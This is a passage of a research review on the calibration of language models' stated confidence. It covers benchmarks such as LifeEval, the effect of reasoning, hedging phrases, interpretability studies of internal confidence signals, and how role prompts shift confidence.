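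Those tests differ in much more than difficulty, however. LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed for the purpose, varies difficulty alone. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, asks for a guess at the age of death, and asks how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. For a guess $k$, a margin of $r$ years, and a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, it is

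$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s)\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

where $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone aged $i$ dies before the next birthday. The product is the chance of surviving to age $i$ in the first place. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. They lowered their confidence for harder questions, but not nearly enough.

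The models' guesses were almost all close to the best possible, with average scores of 48% to 55% against a ceiling of 57%. The models differed mainly in their confidence. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls enough to match the added difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changes. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models, and it was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3.

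Some of the reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage because they appeared to have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of memorisation in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4. On replies without any sign of memorisation, the two Claude models still had lower ECEs (0.037 and 0.071) than the chat models, which ranged from 0.084 to 0.270.

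### Whether reasoning helps

LifeEval suggests that reasoning models are better calibrated, but it compares models that differ in many other ways. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training. It compares ordinary assistants with reasoning models of the same size built from the same base. Developers made these reasoning models by fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, in some cases followed by reinforcement learning. The study also compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1. The table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order, on competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

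| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (assistant) | 9.7% / 0.752 / 0.695 | 39.4% / 0.411 / 0.603 | 5.3% / 0.623 / 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (fine-tuned on reasoning) | 65.7% / 0.240 / 0.813 | 62.6% / 0.217 / 0.798 | 7.3% / 0.702 / 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B (reinforcement learning added) | 51.3% / 0.183 / 0.928 | 63.6% / 0.174 / 0.790 | 6.8% / 0.624 / 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (assistant) | 23.0% / 0.570 / 0.798 | 48.5% / 0.354 / 0.719 | 21.4% / 0.515 / 0.695 |
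| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 68.0% / 0.136 / 0.942 | 68.7% / 0.082 / 0.793 | 29.7% / 0.324 / 0.705 |

On maths and science the reasoning models did much better on every measure. Higher accuracy explains only part of the fall in ECE, since Skywork was less accurate at maths than the fine-tuned model and still had a lower ECE. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so Skywork's average confidence was at most about 70%. AUROC also rose, which means that confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

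On SimpleQA's factual questions, however, the fine-tuned model was worse calibrated than the assistant. Reasoning can't recover a date that the model never learned. The small reasoning models also declined far fewer questions, but this doesn't explain their worse calibration, since their ECE was higher even on the questions that both kinds of model answered. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, as its calibration improved on factual questions too.

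*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5% (both apparently in percentage points). On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned for longer.

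The two studies mostly agree that reasoning helps calibration where it helps accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains of reasoning went with lower confidence, whereas Mei and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget raised it. Both results could hold, because a model that isn't given a set budget reasons longer on harder questions, and the difficulty may be what lowers its confidence. Mei and colleagues set the budget themselves, which is a better test of what extra reasoning does.

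Studies conflict on whether asking a model to reassess its answer improves calibration. When Zeng and colleagues asked R1 in a second turn to assess its SimpleQA answer, its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.324 to 0.551. Mei and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws, and calibration on SimpleQA improved. The instruction to look for flaws probably mattered, since a neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened calibration on average. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident even when asked to look for flaws.

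More reasoning effort doesn't always help newer models either. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but any further change at high effort was within the noise.

### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.05 on SciQ, 0.17 on ConfidenceBench and 0.45 on HaluEval, so a calibration score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used. Mei and colleagues found that across five tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's ECE fell almost exactly in step with increases in its accuracy, as one would expect of a model that always states high confidence. On easier questions, the same model would have appeared well calibrated.

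Studies also differ in how they treat missing answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess at 25%, and many of the refusals came from models that declined, on copyright grounds, to quote a book. Michael and colleagues dropped missing answers, including 54 replies in which a model had written something like "maybe", and kept only questions to which every model had given a readable answer. Zeng and colleagues left out questions that a model declined. Dropping the hardest questions makes a model that can recognize when to decline look better than it is, and removes the evidence of that ability from the results.

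Comparisons between stated confidence and token probability are even more fragile, because token probability depends on the text before the answer. In Kim and Kang's tests, that text determined which signal better separated right answers from wrong ones. When token probability was measured after a bare question, its AUROC was 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When it was measured after the prompt that had produced the answers, its AUROC was 0.757. An instruction to give only a short guess, with no request for confidence, was enough to make the two signals roughly equal. Token probability was also sensitive to the preceding text in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, though much less so when the models chose among lettered options.

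Other choices matter less but still shift the result:

- **How to combine the tokens.** Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean over the whole answer moved the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.05 to 0.06.
- **What counts as right.** Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting an answer that contains it, moved that difference by 0.181 when the bare question came first, and by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Stricter marking lowers accuracy, which brought it closer to the low token probabilities of the first case and further from the high stated figures.
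- **Whose answer to score.** Some researchers read off the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own. After the original prompt, this lowered the average token probability by 0.458.

Across three contexts and two ways of combining tokens, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the best and worst set-ups differed by 0.336 on average, which is more than most of the differences between models in this section.

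*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reported stated confidence far above token probability, whereas Michael and colleagues found token probability somewhat higher than stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. Their models had reasoned before answering, which helps to explain the apparent contradiction. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is nearly certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was.

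### Words in place of numbers

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people read "likely" as about 80%, "probable" as 70% and "possible" as 60%. A model's hedges are useful to people only if the model uses these words in roughly the same way.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether a model's hedging indicates which of its answers are right. They used a table of 115 hedging phrases, each with a value averaged from about 336 human ratings. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 hedge their answers with these phrases, then scored each answer by the human value of its phrases. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths, where they did worse than chance. For GPT-4o on science questions, the scores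 beat two standard measures based on entropy.

The models often used "possible" to express much less doubt than people take it to mean. Duan and colleagues therefore used graded answers to learn new confidence values for such phrases. They treated the average value of the phrases in an answer as its confidence, and chose the values that gave the best logarithmic score. With values fitted to each model, its hedges performed about as well as methods that need many samples per question.

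Such a dictionary is only worth having if the model sticks to it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They gave each phrase a value for each model and task: how far the model's other samples agreed, on average, with the sentences in which it had used the phrase. (This measures whether hedges track the model's consistency, not whether its answers are right.)

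Within one task, the values for each phrase predicted the consistency of new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 0.11 for GPT-5. On a different task the error rose to 0.26. The values were also close together, so "perhaps" and "almost certainly" often marked similar levels of consistency. The order of the hedging phrases varied considerably from task to task, with a rank correlation of 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Counting sentences with no hedge as one of the phrases raised the correlations to 0.88 and 0.86, so a reader can learn more from whether such a model hedges than from which word it uses.

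### What a stated 90% has meant

How well stated confidence matches accuracy varies, and Michael and colleagues' results give a good idea of the range. In nine cases, a model's average confidence on a test was between 88% and 92%.

| Test | Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 99% |
| SciQ | Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 97% |
| SciQ | GPT-4o | 92% | 97% |
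| BoolQ | Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 84% |
| BoolQ | Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 79% |
| BoolQ | Claude Haiku 3 | 90% | 78% |
| HaluEval | Claude Haiku 3 | 89% | 52% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 38% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 34% |

Stated confidence averaged about 90% on each test, but accuracy ranged from 34% on the hardest puzzles to about 80% on trivia and 99% on easy questions. These are averages over whole tests, so they don't show how often answers rated at exactly 90% were right. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

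How hard a question is also depends on the model. On the same logic puzzles, o3 stated an average confidence of 82% and got 97% right, while GPT-4o stated 86% and got 36% right. A user who saw only the stated confidence would have put more trust in the less accurate model. To know how often a model is right when it states 90%, she would need to have checked its answers to similar questions.

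## Whether stated confidence draws on an internal signal of correctness

A model could state 90% confidence because it has estimated whether its answer is right, or because it is responding to something that tends to accompany right answers, such as a familiar topic. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have examined the activations of models with publicly available weights and altered those activations to see how stated confidence changes.

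### How researchers read and change activations

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called its activations. Attention, a step within each layer, brings in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones, so a token's activations can't reflect anything that comes after it. The last layer's activations at the end of the prompt determine the probabilities for the next token.

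A list of activations $h$ can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a property such as confidence may correspond to a direction. Researchers search for such a direction with a linear probe, which computes $w \cdot h + b$. They fit $w$ and $b$ so that the result predicts, for example, whether the answer is right. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness, although the model may never use it.

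Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The researcher adds a multiple of the difference between average activations in high- and low-confidence cases:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}$$

If stated confidence rises and falls with $\alpha$, the direction influences it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a question with its answer intact, then on the same question with the answer scrambled. The researcher copies the activations at one token and one layer from the intact run into the scrambled run. If the original confidence returns, those activations were enough to restore it. Overwriting them with an average tests whether they are necessary.

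### Familiar and unfamiliar names

One internal signal related to knowledge is whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

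In the middle layers, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, "20 Angry Men".

These features affect whether the chat version of the model answers. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. With the known-name feature turned up, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. The researchers had found both features in the base model, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

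Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have a similar mechanism in which refusing is the default. Features that promote "I can't answer" become active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-answer features, which suppress the refusal features, and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin, the refusal features stay active and the model replies that it has no record of him. Artificially boosting the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

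A model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model apparently hallucinated because it recognised his name, even though it couldn't name one of his papers.

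Whether a model recognises a name affects whether it answers more than it affects what the model says about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering its recognition shifted its answers only slightly. They caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts. In an older Gemma chat model, they found another feature whose activity before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire.

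### Confidence formed along with the answer

Name recognition happens before the model answers, but users usually ask for confidence afterwards. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues tested two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model works out its confidence only when asked. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that it evaluates the answer while producing it, stores the result and retrieves it if asked. They also examined whether stated confidence just reports token probability or reflects a separate evaluation.

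The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with no written reasoning. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request, ending in a colon, for a confidence rating. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the activations at the line break can't reflect the request. If changing them changes the rating, the model must have represented something like confidence before the request.

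The table shows the results at the two positions. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Moves the rating, most at layers 21–25 | Moves the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| Restoring activations after scrambling the answer | Partly restores the rating, most at layer 25 | Almost fully restores it after layer 30 |
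| Overwriting activations with an average | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupts it after layer 30 |
| Swapping in activations from another question | Moves the rating towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Does the same at later layers |

The near-complete recovery at the colon is weak evidence of where the model forms its confidence, since the activations there directly produce the rating. The effects at the line break are stronger evidence because they appeared in earlier layers, as expected if the model forms its confidence at the line break and uses it later at the colon. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect. Steering the colon before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, also had no effect, so the rating doesn't seem to come directly from the activations that produced the answer.

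The swap tested whether activations at the line break carry information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

The researchers blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how the information travels. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing it from attending to the line break also made no difference at first, possibly because the original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon that could carry the information.

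With a much shorter prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, with the strongest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22–28. The information therefore seems to move from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

This is good evidence that the model starts evaluating its answer before the request. But the blocking effects are modest, since about four ratings in five did not change, and the researchers describe caching as the dominant route rather than the only one. They found much the same pattern on maths and exam questions, with a numerical scale, and in Qwen2.5-7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, overwriting the line break alone did little, probably because the written reasoning held the same information. (All the researchers work at Google DeepMind,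 which makes Gemma.)

Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38% at layer 40. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, layer 40 comes after the layers where blocking the line break had the most effect, so some of the information in its activations may arrive too late to affect the rating.

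Whatever else went into stated confidence, it was also no better a guide to correctness than token probability. The average token probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If a model evaluates its answers, its stated confidence should presumably be more accurate than it often is. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B with three kinds of prompt, asking for only an answer, only a confidence rating, or both.

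One study sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and calculated the share that were right. It then trained a probe to predict this share from the model's activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence from the model's activations on a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating.

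They compared the directions of the two probes using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Groups of ten directions for each property were also about as far apart as random groups, at an average angle of 76° to 80° compared with 79°.

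Directions at right angles can still carry related information. In a chart of people's height and weight, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. The covariance of the two probes' outputs on the same activations is $w^\top \Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. When the cosine between the probes is zero, this covariance is zero only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions. The result therefore shows that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence differently, but not that they are uncorrelated.

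The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions changed when the prompt asked for an answer and a rating together. Miao and Ungar computed these directions from differences in average activations instead of using the probes. They compared high- with low-confidence cases for one direction and correct with incorrect cases for the other. With the rating-only prompt, the similarity between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

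They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets mistaken for a sign of confidence. However, their joint prompt has the model give its rating before its solution, and they took the activations before the model had written either. The change must therefore have come from the instruction to solve the problem, not from written reasoning. They do report that steering confidence during joint answers reduced accuracy, which is a good reason to ask for the rating and the solution separately.

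Steering could move Mistral's average confidence on maths problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. They also used it to correct the ratings, by setting a target for each question with the accuracy probe and steering the model's rating towards it. On maths problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

This shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but the researchers used a probe to extract it and then passed it on to the rating. The information may also concern the question more than the model, since the probe, much like P(IK), makes its prediction before the model answers. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar acknowledge that larger ones may differ.

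### Confidence as readiness to commit

If stated confidence reflects something beyond token probability but is no better than token probability at identifying right answers, the additional information must be about something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that it is the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

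In this experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence in a separate step. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain. The first stage did not mention this choice. The study covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and the reasoning model Kimi K2 Think, and counted Qwen3 235B twice, with and without reasoning.

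Kumaran measured how well stated confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness, and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The difference averaged +0.16 across all 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. It was close to zero for token probability. The models did abstain more often when they were wrong, so the decision to abstain carried some information about correctness.

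A positive difference could arise even if confidence contained only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below 50%, the estimate will perfectly predict whether the model abstains, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict, and tested what was left. The table shows median AUROCs for the four non-reasoning models on two question sets, along with the reverse calculation.

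| Signal | Correctness | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted the decision but not correctness. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither. This follows only if the noise doesn't affect the decision. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever her barometer reads low will take it even when a low reading is wrong. The barometer's errors therefore predict whether she takes the umbrella but not whether it rains, even though its reading is an estimate of whether it will rain.

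The results show that the extra part of stated confidence is not additional evidence about correctness, at least in the non-reasoning models. In reasoning models, token probability is a poorer standard of comparison because the written reasoning has already determined the answer. Stated confidence identified correct answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons in these models, but it still predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set.

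Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same contrast. Kumaran trained probes on activations at the position right after the answer, before the model saw the instruction to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information that predicts the decision therefore appears only after the model has answered.

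The decision probe's output also fell into two distinct groups. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. The model seems to have sorted its answers into ones to keep and ones to withhold before it was asked to.

The correctness probe, by contrast, did no better than a combination of the model's token probability and two kinds of stated confidence. Miao and Ungar had found much more information about accuracy than the ratings reflected, but the probe revealed no such extra information in Gemma 4.

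To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence and removed its overlap with the direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 along the remainder towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. Steering along the part unique to token probability also changed how often it abstained, so both signals can influence whether the model abstains. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

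### Where the overconfidence comes from

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each confident wrong answer with the right one and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to give high ratings. They then traced which components and connections were responsible for the change.

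The circuit responsible for the effect was small and lay mostly in the middle and late layers. Keeping only 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections reproduced over 70% of the effect, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Mostly the same components mattered for different sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is right.

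Their choice of cases makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. They traced the circuit only in cases where substituting the right answer made the model much less confident, meaning that it strongly preferred its own mistake. Any circuit found in such cases would tend to look insensitive to correctness, or even biased toward wrong answers. However, their further tests with substituted answers also suggested that correctness made little difference.

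Steering the ten most important components improved calibration on questions about obscure facts, lowering ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama 3.2 3B. The Brier score also improved. But lowering every rating would have improved both scores too, so these gains don't show that the ratings became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested whether the same internal features control different ways of expressing doubt. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories about hidden objects. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not in the white one, it *might* be in the blue box. If it isn't in the red one either, it *is* in the blue box. The model answered either in words, where it could say "I don't know", or with a certainty score from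 1 to 5.

They identified 20 features that promoted words such as "might", and amplified them in cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

| Way of expressing doubt | Wrongly certain in uncertain stories | Errors corrected by amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 tested |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score below 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

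Suppressing the same features stopped the model from expressing doubt in words, even where its doubt had been justified. Suppressing the features most associated with certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues therefore describe certainty as the model's default, which a few features must override.

The features hardly affected the numerical score. When the model was wrongly certain, it already gave the score 5 an average probability of 95%, so even a substantial push towards doubt would rarely have changed the output. Still, the features that make the model write "might" evidently don't always lower its score. The doubt in these stories also comes from premises that are visibly missing from the prompt, so the experiment shows how the model expresses uncertainty, not how it detects gaps in its own knowledge.

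### Whether the findings conflict

Qwen3-4B defaulted to certainty and Claude 3.5 Haiku to refusal, but these findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models and tasks were different. Developers train assistants to decline questions about people they don't recognise, but a story about boxes contains no unfamiliar name that could trigger a refusal.

The claim that models evaluate their answers is harder to reconcile with the claim that stated confidence has little to do with accuracy. Part of the conflict comes from when each study measured confidence. Kumaran and colleagues examined confidence in an answer the model had already given. When Miao and Ungar asked for confidence alone, there was no answer to evaluate, so the model could only forecast how well it would do. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

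The two claims are also compatible for confidence in a given answer, because stated confidence can depend heavily on the answer and only weakly on whether it is right. Scrambling the answer dropped Gemma's rating to the lowest level, which shows that the rating depends on the answer. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found also responds to the answer, and Kim and Kang's tests with supplied answers gave similar results.

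The experiments are consistent with the model making a single evaluation just after it answers, which affects both its confidence rating and whether it stands by the answer. This evaluation could be an estimate of correctness that is often mistaken, or a readiness to commit that overlaps with correctness because models learn to withhold bad answers. There is good evidence that the evaluation influences behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is a readiness to commit rather than an estimate of correctness.

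Announcing the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for confidence could help separate these accounts. A higher penalty should make a model less willing to commit but shouldn't change its estimate of whether the answer is right. If stated confidence fell as the penalty rose, that would favour the commitment account. Kumaran compared a cautious and a neutral instruction about abstaining, but the model saw the instruction only after rating its confidence.

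A successful probe may find information that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and stated confidence from the token just after the line break, but steering and patching there did not change the rating. A probe is also trained on many graded answers to find the relevant direction, while the model has to rely on whatever connections its own training created. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a more complicated form.

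Steering a model's activations comes closer to showing what the model uses, but it can mislead, since a large enough change may produce effects that never occur in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues added changes about twice as large as the activations themselves. Kumaran and colleagues checked that their changes stayed within the ordinary variation between questions, so their results are more convincing on this point.

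Calibration training has raised the AUROC of stated confidence as well as lowering its ECE, which is some evidence that models can learn to use more of this information. It is unclear whether the training connects an existing signal to the confidence rating or teaches the model a new way to evaluate its answers. Repeating the probing and steering experiments on the same model before and after training would help answer that.

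## How role framing and reminders change stated confidence

Prompts that assign a model a role or remind it to be careful can change its stated confidence a lot while hardly changing its accuracy. This suggests that stated confidence doesn't come only from an evaluation of the answer.

A role or reminder in the prompt can cause a uniform shift, making the model less (or more) confident in every answer, or it can improve sorting by widening the gap between the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. A shift alone can make calibration look much better without helping a user find the wrong answers, as with the imaginary Models A and B.

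### Expert and lay roles

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B batches of ten science questions, ranging from high-school to PhD level. One prompt told the model that it was an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and asked it to answer the questions. A separate prompt asked how many of the ten such a person could answer. Compared with their estimates for themselves, all three models were more overconfident about the expert and less confident about the layman. Their accuracy was about the same in every role.

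In the second prompt, the model has to predict how many questions a person called A, such as a layman in physics, can answer. A low number is a sensible forecast for a real layman. It is wrong only because the model answers just as well when told to answer as a layman as it does without the role. The result therefore shows that a role changes how many questions the model predicts the character can answer, but not that the model has become less sure of its own answers.

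Xiong and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was "confident" or "cautious" and saw almost no change in its stated confidence. Differences between the experiments explain most of the apparent conflict with Xu and colleagues. Xiong's roles described a manner and the model rated its own answer, whereas Xu's roles described a level of competence and the model forecast someone else's score without seeing any answers. A model could easily respond to a role that describes competence but not to one that describes manner.

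For roles defined by race, gender and age, Xu and colleagues did use the second person ("how many questions you can answer correctly"). Claude's and Llama's estimates were below their actual scores for every group, and lower for women than for men, while GPT-4o's estimates were nearly even. The findings on race are hard to use because the paper describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others in its list of contributions but as underconfident in its conclusion.

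### Asking for confidence before the answer

The same paper proposes a remedy for overconfidence called answer-free confidence estimation. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer, without answering any. It answers them in a separate prompt. The estimate resembles P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues' probability that a model can answer a question, except that the model states it in its response and one number covers ten questions.

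The table gives ECE averaged over nine combinations of subject and level. The paper's own column of averages seems to have GPT-4o and Claude swapped, so the averages here are calculated from its individual results. The middle column helps separate the effect of leaving out the answers from the effect of asking about ten questions at once.

| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Score out of ten, estimated after answering | Score out of ten, estimated without answering |
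|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

About half of GPT-4o's improvement came from asking about ten questions at once. For the other two models, nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out the answers.

Whether the new prompt improved a model's judgement or just lowered its estimates depends on the model. ECE fell by more than half on the PhD-level questions, where all three models had been badly overconfident. But on high-school and college biology, which the models mostly got right, it rose from about 0.02 to 0.14 for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.14 for Claude, as one would expect if the prompt lowered their estimates more or less regardless of difficulty. GPT-4o's change was more useful because it lowered its confidence where it was weak. Compared with its estimates after answering,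 its expected score fell from 69% to 51% on PhD-level chemistry and stayed at 99% on high-school biology.

Even GPT-4o improved only at telling hard batches from easy ones. If it forecasts five correct answers out of ten, a user still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried the method on 100 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87% to 25%, while its accuracy was 36%, so it went from far too confident to underconfident. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for the new method, but this can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here.

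It is unclear why leaving out the answer helps. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model has to produce an answer, that task dominates and the model defaults to a standard level of confidence. Another possibility is that giving an answer biases the model in favor of it.

### Simulated personalities

A longer description of a character can have an effect where a single word such as "cautious" had none. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rate a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then rate their confidence in each judgement. The prompt for both steps could include a paragraph describing someone very high or very low in one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

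Models playing a character with low conscientiousness, who goes with the flow and leaves things until the last minute, were less overconfident than the same models without a role in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and test collection. Playing a very neurotic character also reduced overconfidence in every model except DeepSeek-V3. Playing a highly conscientious character made models more confident when they were right, but did little to lower their confidence when they were wrong. Models playing an extravert were mostly not overconfident, although psychologists would expect an extravert to be.

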